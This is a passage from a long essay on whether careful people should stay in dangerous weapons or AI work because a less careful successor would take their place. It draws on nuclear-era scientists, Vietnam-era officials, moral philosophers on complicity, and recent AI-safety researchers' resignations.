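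The harm model leaves out what happens to the people involved. When the state turns to the next scientist on its list, a refusal may shift the threat onto him. Jafar was already in custody when Barzan approached al-Shahristani, so al-Shahristani's refusal did not cause Jafar's detention. But if al-Shahristani had accepted, Saddam might have had less use for Jafar. A refuser who counts only the bomb's victims will miss this harm, though it is hard to blame anyone else for a dictator's threat.

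A frightened scientist who accepts weapons work might still do some good by working slowly or badly, but would have to hide it from an employer who is watching for it. Beria's practice of giving two teams similar tasks would have made slow work easy to spot, because the other team would have finished first.

### Refusing missile-defence work in the United States

American scientists had more freedom to refuse. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, and the government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop it. Many scientists thought the defence could not work and would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

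David Parnas, a software engineer who had long consulted for the US Navy, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985. He did not object to military work in general, but he thought nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software this system needed. The programmers could not know in advance what an attack would look like, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would have no time to fix mistakes during a battle that lasted minutes.

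Colleagues who shared some of his doubts argued that the government was going to spend the money anyway, so scientists might as well make good use of it. This is close to the replacement argument, except that they did not claim a less careful person would otherwise take the money. Their reasoning would justify accepting funds for almost any project a government had firmly decided on.

The panel finished its work without Parnas and reported in December 1985 that the necessary computing was feasible if the designers chose a decentralised system, whose parts could work without close coordination. It also criticised the contractors for treating software as something to add after choosing the weapons. Parnas did not accept that decentralising the system solved the problem, because nobody could test how the parts would behave together in a real attack.

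Parnas's role was closer to a safety post than a development post. Such a panel advises the government on whether a plan will work, and a vacancy on it does not slow the plan down. If he had stayed, he could have written a dissent or argued for a more sceptical report. But the remaining members were somewhat critical themselves, and the programme's managers could have welcomed the panel's general conclusion and ignored his dissent.

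Other scientists refused as a group. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the missile-defence programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the physics faculty at twenty leading departments. The programme's managers replied that they had several thousand applications for research money, far more than they could fund.

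Both counts could be accurate, but each side had a reason to publicise a large number, and neither count measures what happened to the work. Many of the signers would never have applied, so their pledges did not shrink the pool of applicants. Some applicants may have been worse scientists than the signers, or may have wanted to study something only loosely related to missile defence. If a typical grant had ten qualified applicants, nine would have to refuse before the programme had any difficulty awarding it.

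Of these cases, the pledge is the most likely to have caused a selection effect, because it separated people according to their views. Those who signed thought the project was dangerous or impossible, so the scientists who took the money were probably less sceptical on average. That could matter when officials later asked the grant-holders whether the technology was working. But a university physicist with a grant to study lasers had little influence on what the government would eventually build, and most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, where the pledge did not apply.

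### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff had more influence, as the head of nuclear weapons design at the Livermore laboratory in California, which Edward Teller had helped to found. The laboratory was developing the X-ray laser, which was supposed to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood told senior officials that the laser was far closer to working than Woodruff believed.

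Woodruff wrote letters to correct them, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, refused to send the letters. In October 1985 Woodruff resigned from the post but stayed at the laboratory, and George Miller, another of its weapons scientists, succeeded him. The dispute became public two years later. Work on the laser continued for some years but never produced a weapon.

The replacement argument implies that Woodruff should have stayed. He was well informed, had direct authority over the research, and was trying to stop the government from relying on exaggerated claims. He also objected from inside before he resigned. But he had no authority over what Teller, an outsider with direct access to the White House, told politicians about the research, and he could do only what Batzel allowed about that.

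Miller was no less able than Woodruff, and he later became the director of the laboratory. But skill at designing weapons does not show how willing someone is to contradict Teller, which was the kind of care that mattered here. Anyone in Woodruff's old post would also have reported to Batzel, so Miller's character may have mattered less than it would have in a more independent job.

### Comparing the successors

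The table lists what happened to each post. The final column is about the care relevant to that job, not the successor's general character.

| Who refused or left | Post or work | Who took over, and when | What happened to the work | Was the successor less careful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Seat on the bomb committee | Nobody named | Continued on the plan he opposed | Unknown |
| Kapitsa, 1946 | Director of the institute | Aleksandrov, at once | Kapitsa lost control of his research there | Unknown |
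| Landau, 1953 | Bomb calculations | Khalatnikov, at once | Continued | No sign of it |
| Al-Shahristani, 1980 | Bomb research | Jafar, about a year later | Expanded after the Israeli attack | Yes, about the treaty |
| Parnas, 1985 | Seat on the computing panel | Nobody needed | Panel called the computing feasible | Does not apply |
| Signers of the pledge, 1985–86 | Missile-defence grants | Other applicants | Continued | Probably less sceptical as a group |
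| Woodruff, 1985 | Head of weapons design | Miller, soon afterwards | Continued for some years | Unknown |

Jafar is the only named successor who clearly took less care than the person who refused, and he worked in a country where the refuser had no real freedom to act differently. Khalatnikov is the clearest example of a successor who was equally able and apparently no less scrupulous. Miller was also capable, but his scruples are harder to judge. The work did not depend on finding a successor for Kapitsa on his committee or for Parnas on his panel.

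These cases therefore support the replacement argument's first premise, that someone will do the job anyway. The second, that a less careful person will do it, has little support outside Iraq and perhaps the pledge. The evidence is mostly against the third, that a careful person who stays can influence the project. Woodruff had more authority over his project than any of the others, yet he could not get a letter sent. Kapitsa could write directly to Stalin, but that did not give him control of the bomb project and may have contributed to the nine-year interruption of his career.

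### The refusers who left no record

All the scientists here were prominent. Kapitsa had already won the Stalin Prize twice, and Landau was one of the world's best theorists. Al-Shahristani was a chief scientific adviser, and Parnas and Woodruff were well known in their fields. Historians and journalists know what happened because these people wrote letters, gave interviews or had colleagues who wrote memoirs. Al-Shahristani could tell his story only because he escaped from prison. Other scientists who said no to Saddam or Stalin may have died without anybody recording why.

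This bias could distort the comparison in either direction. Prominent scientists are harder to replace than junior ones, so if the work went on without them, it would probably have gone on without someone less important. But a government also tries harder to fill a prominent post, and it has the best candidates to choose from. A laboratory recruiting its fortieth chemist may leave the job empty or hire someone mediocre, and historians would not write about it.

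Refusals that succeeded may also be harder to find than failed ones. If a government asks several scientists to build a weapon and all of them decline, it may drop the idea before there is a project for historians to study. Every case here involves a project that already had money and political support, where refusal would probably have the least effect.

Successors are even less well documented than refusers. Jafar published a book about his work, but people who take over a controversial job seldom say whether they hesitated, and those who did have reasons to keep quiet. Finding out how often successors are less careful than the people who refused would require an employer's recruitment files, including the names of those who turned the job down. Weapons laboratories have such files, but governments are probably less willing to open them than almost any others.

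## Does staying change the person who stays?

The cases so far compare a person who left with whoever took over. The replacement argument also depends on the person who stays remaining careful, sometimes for decades. That assumption fails if she is co-opted. It also fails if she keeps all her beliefs but stops acting on them, which lowers her care in the harm model just as much.

One of the most detailed inside accounts of how staying changes people comes from government. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966 and came to doubt the Vietnam War while there. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), written after he moved to Harvard, he tried to explain how able and decent officials had produced a calamity. Scientists at weapons laboratories and AI companies have since described some of the same pressures.

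### One decision after another

Thomson argued that an official who takes part in a decision acquires a stake in it, and that the stake grows with each later decision. Somebody might talk him out of the first one, but later, changing his mind means admitting that a series of decisions was wrong.

Officials who wanted peace also helped escalate the Vietnam War. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who strongly opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending American ground troops to the South instead, as something to bargain with. Other civilians who wanted peace supported the bombing, hoping to force early talks. By late 1965 the United States was doing both, and there were no negotiations. Each group had backed what it saw as the lesser evil, and the replacement argument gives careful insiders a reason to do the same.

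Thomson's own compromises were smaller. In September 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. He later called the attempt a gesture toward his conscience. He stayed until 1966.

### The pull of the problem

The physicist Robert Wilson led the cyclotron group at Los Alamos. In *The Day after Trinity*, a documentary about Robert Oppenheimer, he says he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany surrendered. Given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he hadn't. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had done it. Rotblat had left the same laboratory less than five months before the surrender, so Wilson too had evidently believed his cover story.

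Wilson remembered working until he nearly dropped, which made it hard to stop and think. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and a physicist on the project, said that hatred of fascism had driven the work, but that nobody slowed down after the German surrender because "the machinery had caught us in its trap". The physicist Freeman Dyson says in the second part of *The Day after Trinity* that he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" and that scientists find it irresistible.

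In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson describes calling a meeting about the impact of the bomb, although Oppenheimer had warned him against holding it. He thought the meeting took place between January and April 1945. About twenty people discussed why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion, pointing out that the United Nations was about to hold its founding conference in San Francisco. The group agreed that the new organisation needed to know about the bomb, which the military might otherwise keep secret, so they should finish it and demonstrate it.

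Wilson called this a "rationalization". The reason had a deadline, since the conference opened on 25 April and ended in June. The scientists kept working after that, and the laboratory did not test a bomb until 16 July, so this was probably not why they continued.

After the war Wilson gave up his security clearance and returned to his prewar pacifism. He had kept his values at Los Alamos but had been too busy to act on them.

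### Careers and clearances

Many American diplomats in Saigon remembered that Senate committees had publicly attacked colleagues who reported frankly from China during the Second World War, because they had criticised the Chinese Nationalists. According to Thomson, this memory discouraged candid reports about the strengths of the communist Viet Cong insurgents and the weaknesses of the South Vietnamese government. Officials in Washington, including any who wanted to object, then had less accurate information.

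Scientists at the Livermore laboratory needed security clearances to do their jobs. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reviews *Nuclear Rites*, a study of the laboratory by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. The review reports that security checks frequently led scientists to police their own behaviour, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings. Scientists therefore had a reason to avoid meetings where they might have heard the best case against their work.

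### Influence saved for later

Thomson thought that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. To protect it, officials gave way on one issue so that they would carry more weight on the next. Thomson called this a trap. It discouraged them from speaking out inside the government and from resigning to speak outside it, since anyone who left would lose even a marginal chance of preventing something bad. Some of the most senior officials also kept quiet, though they were rich and famous and had nothing left to prove.

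Saving influence for later makes sense only if the chance of success falls by a smaller factor than the stakes rise. Suppose an official can make only one serious objection. If he objects now, he has a 30% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, so he can expect to prevent 30. If he waits a year, the harm at stake will be 200 units, but his colleagues will be more committed and his chance will have fallen to 10%, so he can expect to prevent only 20. Thomson's account of how officials become invested in their decisions suggests that the chance falls quickly.

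The trap also makes staying feel more necessary as a project gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. For someone in a building post, this feeling is mistaken, because the size of the harm cancels out of the decision in the harm model. It may be justified in a safety post, where a researcher may be able to remove more harm as the danger grows, if her superiors still listen to her.

### Dissent that everyone expects

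Thomson called one process he watched "the domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wanted to stay in the group and his colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so they gave him a recognised role. George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and the others invited him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having given his view a full hearing. Meanwhile, the war kept escalating. President Johnson reportedly used to greet another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that being called his superior's "favorite dove" gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

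Thomson conceded that the war might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. That would follow from the replacement argument, but Thomson offered no evidence either way.

Officials also used the doubters to calm the public. A senior colleague of Thomson's who doubted the war spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. He answered letters from important critics, wrote conciliatory language for speeches, and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. He and Thomson had orders to keep these visitors away from the busy policy-makers, most of whom had no doubts. The colleague's reassuring presence may have done more harm than good, even if his private opinions never changed.

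Thomson's article also contains some of the best support for the replacement argument's second premise. As the war became more important, superiors replaced the increasingly pessimistic experts with "can-do guys" who were loyal and energetic but knew less. These successors were less careful because their superiors chose them for loyalty. A doubter with such superiors can expect a worse successor if she resigns, but they may also replace her if she stays and starts to get in the way.

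### Tired people

Thomson considered exhaustion the most crucial and underrated factor. Many of the officials making Vietnam policy had been in their jobs for four to seven years, and he thought they had lost their imagination and sense of proportion and become irritable and defensive. He repeated a story about Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War who spared Kyoto. When asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson supposedly said to find a few able men who believed it was possible, work them until they stopped believing it, then replace them.

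The replacement argument for staying weakens if the job wears people down, because a fresh successor may be more careful than a tired incumbent. Suppose an engineer's care, on a scale where 1 means she does no harm, starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.05 a year, while a successor would start at 0.3. If there is an 80% chance that her employer would replace her, and an unfilled job does no harm, she does less harm by staying until her care falls below 0.44, a little over three years in, and less by leaving after that. She could reasonably stay longer if the job would wear down her successor as well. She would need to revisit the decision during her career, though a tired person may be a poor judge of how tired she is.

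### Learning to see weapons work as ethical

Gusterson, a former peace activist, spent about two and a half years studying Livermore's scientists at the end of the Cold War. He had no clearance and could enter only the cafeteria, so he lodged with employees, went to church with them and joined their sports teams. In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said that most of those he got to know were liberals, not the conservatives he had expected, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War as students. A professor who had trained several of them said that his kinder students went to the weapons laboratories and the cut-throat ones became professors. This is one professor's impression, but it is the opposite of the sorting that Schneider and colleagues found among students in Zurich.

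Few of the scientists told Gusterson that they had joined because they wanted to design nuclear weapons. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. Donald King, a former administrator, quit and joined the antinuclear movement. In a passage of *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he says that most employees needed work, got an offer at good pay and never gave the morality of it much thought.

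The scientists Gusterson met had a moral case for their work, whatever their reasons for joining. They believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace and that nobody would ever use them. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled a designer who said he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral.

Nuclear tests strengthened this confidence. Designers might work seventy or eighty hours a week in the last weeks before a test. MIT Technology Review reports Gusterson's argument that each success reinforced their belief that competent people could control the weapons, a belief they extended to the politics of nuclear deterrence. The scientists also avoided the language of killing, calling a bomb a "device" and its victims "carbonized". But experience could also weaken a scientist's confidence. One man was so frightened by an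 above-ground explosion that he wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons.

In almost every interview, the scientist told Gusterson that he thought about the ethics of his work but his colleagues did not. Gusterson concluded that they were all thinking about it, but that the laboratory gave them no opportunity to do so together. This is a problem for the replacement argument, because each scientist would base his guess about his successor on a low opinion of his colleagues. If they all believe they are unusually scrupulous, they will all conclude that they should stay, and most will be wrong about the difference it makes.

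### Staying at an AI company

Mrinank Sharma, the former head of safeguards research at Anthropic, had been there for two years when he resigned. In his resignation letter, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote warmly about his colleagues and listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but did not say in the letter who applied the pressure or what people set aside. Sharma wrote that he had gone into more detail in two internal documents, one about improving accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

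Sharma's letter is therefore good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt such pressure, but weak evidence about whether the pressure changed any decisions. He also wrote that society more widely struggles to act on its values, so he was not blaming the company alone.

Some staff who stayed at Anthropic do not seem to have become complacent about the danger. In September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

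Hubinger clearly did not forget the danger, so he was not co-opted in that sense. But he and Coxon seem to have disagreed about their employer. Coxon said it was not acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed it was "trying its best". Both statements could be true, since a company can try its best at something it should not be doing. Insiders are also more likely to soften their view of their employer than their view of the technology, because they like their colleagues and need to justify working there.

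On Thomson's account, such warnings could also be domesticated dissent. The head of alignment research is expected to worry, and a company can let him do so publicly without changing its plans. Unlike Ball, Hubinger spoke in public, where outsiders could use what he said to press for regulation. To tell whether he also has more influence inside the company, one would need to know whether his objections changed any decisions.

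### Learning or co-optation?

People who stay may become less worried for good reasons. A researcher who joins an AI company expecting recklessness may find that the tests are thorough and the managers listen. Outsiders could easily mistake her change of mind for co-optation. Learning can also lead people to leave. Rotblat asked to leave when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the same week as Sharma, wrote of a "slow realization" that the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

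People who leave have their own reasons to slant the story. Someone who has given up a salary and colleagues will want to believe that staying would have corrupted them. Thomson was criticizing a war he had helped defend in public, and his account of how decent people become trapped also excuses him. Wilson spoke decades later, knowing what had happened to Hiroshima.

A teaching page from McMaster University describes a Livermore physicist whom Gusterson called "Sylvia", a Japanese-American whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima. She said she had taken the job partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. By 1987 she was designing warheads and opposed a halt to nuclear testing, because she thought existing weapons might change with age and become unpredictable. She may have learned something about warheads that protesters did not know, or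 she may have adopted the laboratory's priorities. Her story fits either explanation, since she described her earlier views only after joining.

It would help to compare what insiders know with what informed outsiders know. Livermore's designers understood warheads far better than their critics did. But Gusterson told Caldicott that most people he met in the weapons laboratories were unaware of Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. One designer insisted that no such commitment existed, so Gusterson posted him a copy of the treaty. If insiders were simply learning more, we would not expect them to miss this.

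Surveys of current staff could suggest that staying changes people's views when it doesn't. Suppose a company hires 100 researchers, half of whom are worried about its work. Over five years nobody changes their mind, but 30 of the worried researchers leave and only 10 of the others do. Of the 60 who remain, 20 are worried, so the share has fallen from a half to a third. An investigator would need to record people's views before they joined and follow the same individuals, including those who left. It would also help to follow people who turned down similar jobs, because outsiders also change their minds as the technology develops.

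Thomson, Wilson and the people Gusterson interviewed all described their earlier views from memory. AI researchers who published estimates of the risk before taking a job could provide better evidence, since anyone can compare those estimates with what the researchers say now. If an insider can name the fact that changed her mind, and can convince a well-informed outsider who has nothing to gain, that is also a good sign that she learned something. A return to earlier views soon after leaving, as with Wilson's pacifism, suggests that the job caused the change.

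A researcher can make the test easier by writing down in advance what would make her leave and giving a copy to somebody outside the organisation. Wilson could have written in 1943 that he would stop if Germany was defeated. He could still have continued in May 1945, but he would have had to explain what had changed, at a time when he was working too hard to raise the question himself.

Companies also set such limits for themselves. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Employees who had joined partly because of that commitment then had to decide whether to stay. Any who had written down beforehand how much it mattered to them could check whether they still agreed.

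## Is staying complicity if a worse person would have done the job?

A careful engineer who helps build a dangerous system may be complicit even if all four premises of the replacement argument are true. Philosophers disagree about how complicit she is if her successor would have been worse.

### Jim and George

One side of this dispute holds that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, a view Williams called "negative responsibility". In his half of Smart and Williams, he argued that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, cannot avoid this view. If only the state of the world counts, it does not matter whether I cause a harm or fail to stop somebody else from causing it.

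The story of George has a companion, in which a botanist called Jim wanders into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers there are about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, to discourage protest. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

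Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim and wrong about George, so he was not claiming that it is always wrong to do a bad thing to prevent a worse one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he later said such examples were meant to remind readers of the experience that a theory leaves out.

In judging these stories, the utilitarian ignores whose plans the action belongs to. Pedro will kill the villagers because he and the captain intend to. Jim's refusal gives them the opportunity, but it does not make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim that the refusal left him no alternative. Likewise, the rival chemist's zeal for chemical weapons is his own, even if George could have kept him out of the laboratory by taking the job.

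Williams called George's opposition to these weapons a commitment, meaning something a person has built his life around. A utilitarian would tell George to count it as one satisfaction among everybody's, and to set it aside because the total is better if he takes the job than if a more zealous man does. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's deepest convictions and his actions.

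Williams did not fully explain why Jim's case is different, but he gave some hints. Our objection to killing people may largely be that they end up dead, and Jim can act on that by saving nineteen villagers. The villagers are also real and in front of him, while George's victims are hypothetical or far away. This would put most weapons scientists closer to George. An AI researcher who expects her own generation to die is closer to Jim in one respect, since the people at risk already exist. But Jim knows what his shot will achieve, and she does not know whether her work will save anyone.

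The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford replied in 2000 that any plausible morality will sometimes ask people to put aside their commitments in an emergency, and that in a world with so much extreme poverty, emergencies are common. If she is right, utilitarians are not unusual in asking George for a sacrifice.

Williams's objection can also be read as a psychological point that Ashford's reply does not fully answer. Someone who would drop a conviction whenever the expected consequences change may not really hold it. This is awkward for people who use the replacement argument, because they want the careful candidate for scruples she does not give up easily, yet they begin by asking her to give one up.

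### Glover on "someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, took the consequentialist side. He began with a scientist who admits it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover pointed out this would excuse almost anything, since someone will always agree to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he found it very hard to refute.

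Glover first separated the excuse that someone else would do the job from a weaker one, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The whole village goes hungry again, but every bandit claims to have done no harm because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch. Under this "principle of divisibility", an engineer in a team of a hundred cannot excuse herself by saying that her share of the danger is too small to notice.

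The principle does not rebut the scientist's argument, because the total harm stays the same if somebody else takes his job. Glover also thought it doesn't help to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of the act is accepting weapons work that an equally qualified person would otherwise accept. If every scientist in that position accepted, the world would be no worse than if they had all refused. Ignoring what other people would do gives a different answer, but it can be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

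Glover thought that side effects often defeat the excuse:

- A scientist who refuses can look for useful research instead, which the other applicants may not care about doing.
- His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he accepts, he will look like a hypocrite when he criticises others for doing it.
- If he plans to do as little as he can without being dismissed, he will have to deceive people for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.
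- He may come to feel a disgust with himself that his reasons cannot dispel, and Glover thought people need some self-respect to behave morally at all.

Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same. For example, a small party that wins more votes in one election looks more worth voting for in the next. Refusals might spread through a profession in the same way, though he warned that it is usually impossible to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

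Glover then imagined a scientist for whom the side effects are too weak to justify refusing. This man is obscure, so few people will notice what he does. He has a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work. Glover thought the scientist should accept the argument and take the job if the balance of effects favours it. He saw no good way to decide which acts belong on a list of absolute prohibitions, or to know what disasters the list might lead to.

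Glover limits the replacement argument without rejecting it. A scientist has to show that taking the job has better effects overall, including those on his colleagues, his character and the work he would otherwise have done. The harm model leaves out most of these effects.

Glover concluded that people who accept the argument should sometimes not publish the fact. The teaching notes *Making No Difference* (2021), from Pomona College, explain the concern behind this, that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. In Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment, participants took the money more often when somebody else might take it anyway, which suggests that he was right to worry.

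### Clean hands

Glover used the name "Solzhenitsyn principle" for the attitude of someone who refuses even when refusing does more harm. The name refers to a passage in the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture about letting lies come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover objected that other people will probably suffer so that such a person can keep his hands clean.

He compared this with a story in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman lies in a lake of fire. Her only good deed was to give a beggar an onion, so an angel holds out the onion to pull her out. When other sinners grab it too, she kicks them away and shouts that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

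Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He agreed that some people deserve the criticism because they care more about seeing themselves as caring than about others, like a man who acts from an image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. But he added that utilitarians can be vain about their benevolence too. Someone who says "not through me" may fear contamination, but may also be horrified by what the weapon does to people, and so be thinking about the victims rather than themselves.

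This seems a good answer to the charge of vanity, but it does not help the nineteen villagers who die if Jim refuses. Glover drew a similar distinction. If Jim said he could not bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable trait that had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity, Glover would tell him about the onion. He thought Jim was wrong to refuse in both cases.

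Williams replied that nobody can have such a trait and also override it whenever utilitarianism requires it. Anyone who wants there to be people who are revolted by killing must accept that they will sometimes refuse to shoot when a utilitarian would. Such people also make dangerous research posts harder to fill.

Even the people best known for applying consequentialist reasoning to careers do not always favour taking the job. In an 80,000 Hours article on whether it is ever acceptable to take a harmful job in order to do more good, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill concluded that taking seriously harmful work is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger than the harm. One of their reasons is moral uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to the view that causing serious harm is wrong in itself should not ignore that view because the benefits slightly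 outweigh the harm. They allowed for exceptions, so their judgment of George would depend on how much difference he makes, while Williams's would not.

### Taking part in what others do

In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gave a different account of why a replaceable person may still be responsible, discussing the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, hardly anyone who bombed the city would be accountable for destroying it.

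Kutz proposed that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. A participant need not want the result, as long as she acts in order to do her share of the joint work. An engineer who trains a dangerous model is doing her share of building it, even if a keen successor would have taken her place. A saboteur who only pretends to do her share is a harder case, and so is Schindler. But an engineer who works competently and a little more cautiously than her successor would is clearly taking part.

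Kutz thought some participants are less guilty than the person who planned the attack. How much blame is appropriate depends on each person's part and on who is doing the blaming. Survivors of a bombing, for example, may reasonably expect some acknowledgement from the bomber's navigator, but a stranger has no standing to demand it.

This account fits the common reaction to the Belsen example better than Glover's does, since people condemn the guard without asking who else applied. Its weakness is that it gives no guidance on what to do. The engineer can agree that she will be accountable and still think she ought to take the job.

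In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity is always a reason against doing something, but that other reasons can be stronger. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The people who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid, so agencies that fed the refugees also helped the killers. In their view, an aid worker can be complicit and still be right to stay.

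They graded complicity by four factors. These are how bad the main wrong is (B), how responsible the helper is for her own act (R), how much she contributes (C), and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). Responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that the project is wrong. Contribution depends on such things as how essential her help is, how close it is to the final harm, and whether she can undo it. They combined the factors as

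complicity = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

The table applies this to a company building a dangerous model, assuming for the sake of argument that building it is wrong. It compares a worried engineer who helps build the model, the less careful person who would otherwise have her job, and a worried safety researcher who tests the model for dangerous behaviour. The numbers are hypothetical and run from 0 to 1, with B set at 1 for all three.

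| Factor | Worried engineer | Less careful successor | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (R) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Contribution (C) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shared purpose (S) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Complicity | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The engineer is more complicit than her successor, although she does less harm, because she knows what she is helping to do and he thinks the project is fine. Someone could object that he ought to have known, which would raise his R. But if his ignorance partly excuses him, a worried person who takes the job to keep him out is more complicit than he would have been. This is an awkward result for the replacement argument, whose ideal candidate understands the danger.

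The safety researcher scores much lower because she contributes little to building the model and does not share the aim of releasing it. But if the company cannot release a model without her approval, her contribution becomes essential. Raising C to 0.7 for this reason would give her a score of 0.56, the same as the engineer's. The power to stop a release therefore lets a safety researcher do more good and gives her more reason to stay, but it also makes her more complicit if she lets a dangerous model through.

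The formula looks more precise than the subject allows. Nobody can measure shared purpose to one decimal place, and a critic might reasonably multiply where Lepora and Goodin add. But the formula shows that the successor's character does not affect the engineer's own score. The successor's character matters only when she weighs her complicity against the harm she would prevent by staying.

### The lesser evil

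Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, distrusted the argument that staying is justified if it prevents something worse. In a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she discussed officials who kept their posts under Hitler and later defended themselves this way. They argued that a person who faces two evils has a duty to choose the lesser, and that refusing to choose is irresponsible. Arendt noted that people who reject this reasoning are usually accused of being unwilling to get their hands dirty.

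Hannah Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil very quickly forget that they chose an evil. She also thought that governments use this tendency deliberately. The Nazis introduced their measures against the Jews in stages, and at each stage some people cooperated because refusing might make things worse, until nothing worse could have happened.

Williams had described a similar process in moral philosophy. Someone who accepts that an extreme emergency would justify a terrible act gets used to comparing outcomes, and then sees no reason not to compare them in ordinary cases too. Arendt's claim overlaps with the worry about co-optation, but an official can help a regime without being co-opted. Someone may hate the regime throughout and still help it at every stage because the alternative really is worse each time.

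Arendt's warning exposes a gap in the replacement argument, which compares one person with one successor at one moment. A person who would have refused the tenth demand if it had come first may accept it after nine others, each only slightly worse than the last, so she has to consider the whole series before she accepts the first. The lesser evil can still be the right choice, as it was when Schindler chose it and saved lives. A slide towards genocide also does not show how often people who compromise go on compromising in less extreme circumstances.

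### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to work at Anthropic. His job was to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. He explained his decision in an essay, where he concedes more to the company's critics than its supporters usually do.

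He thought there was at least a 10% chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future. He also thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. In his view, no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He did not think the benefits of advanced AI justified the risk, and the only viable justification he saw for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it instead.

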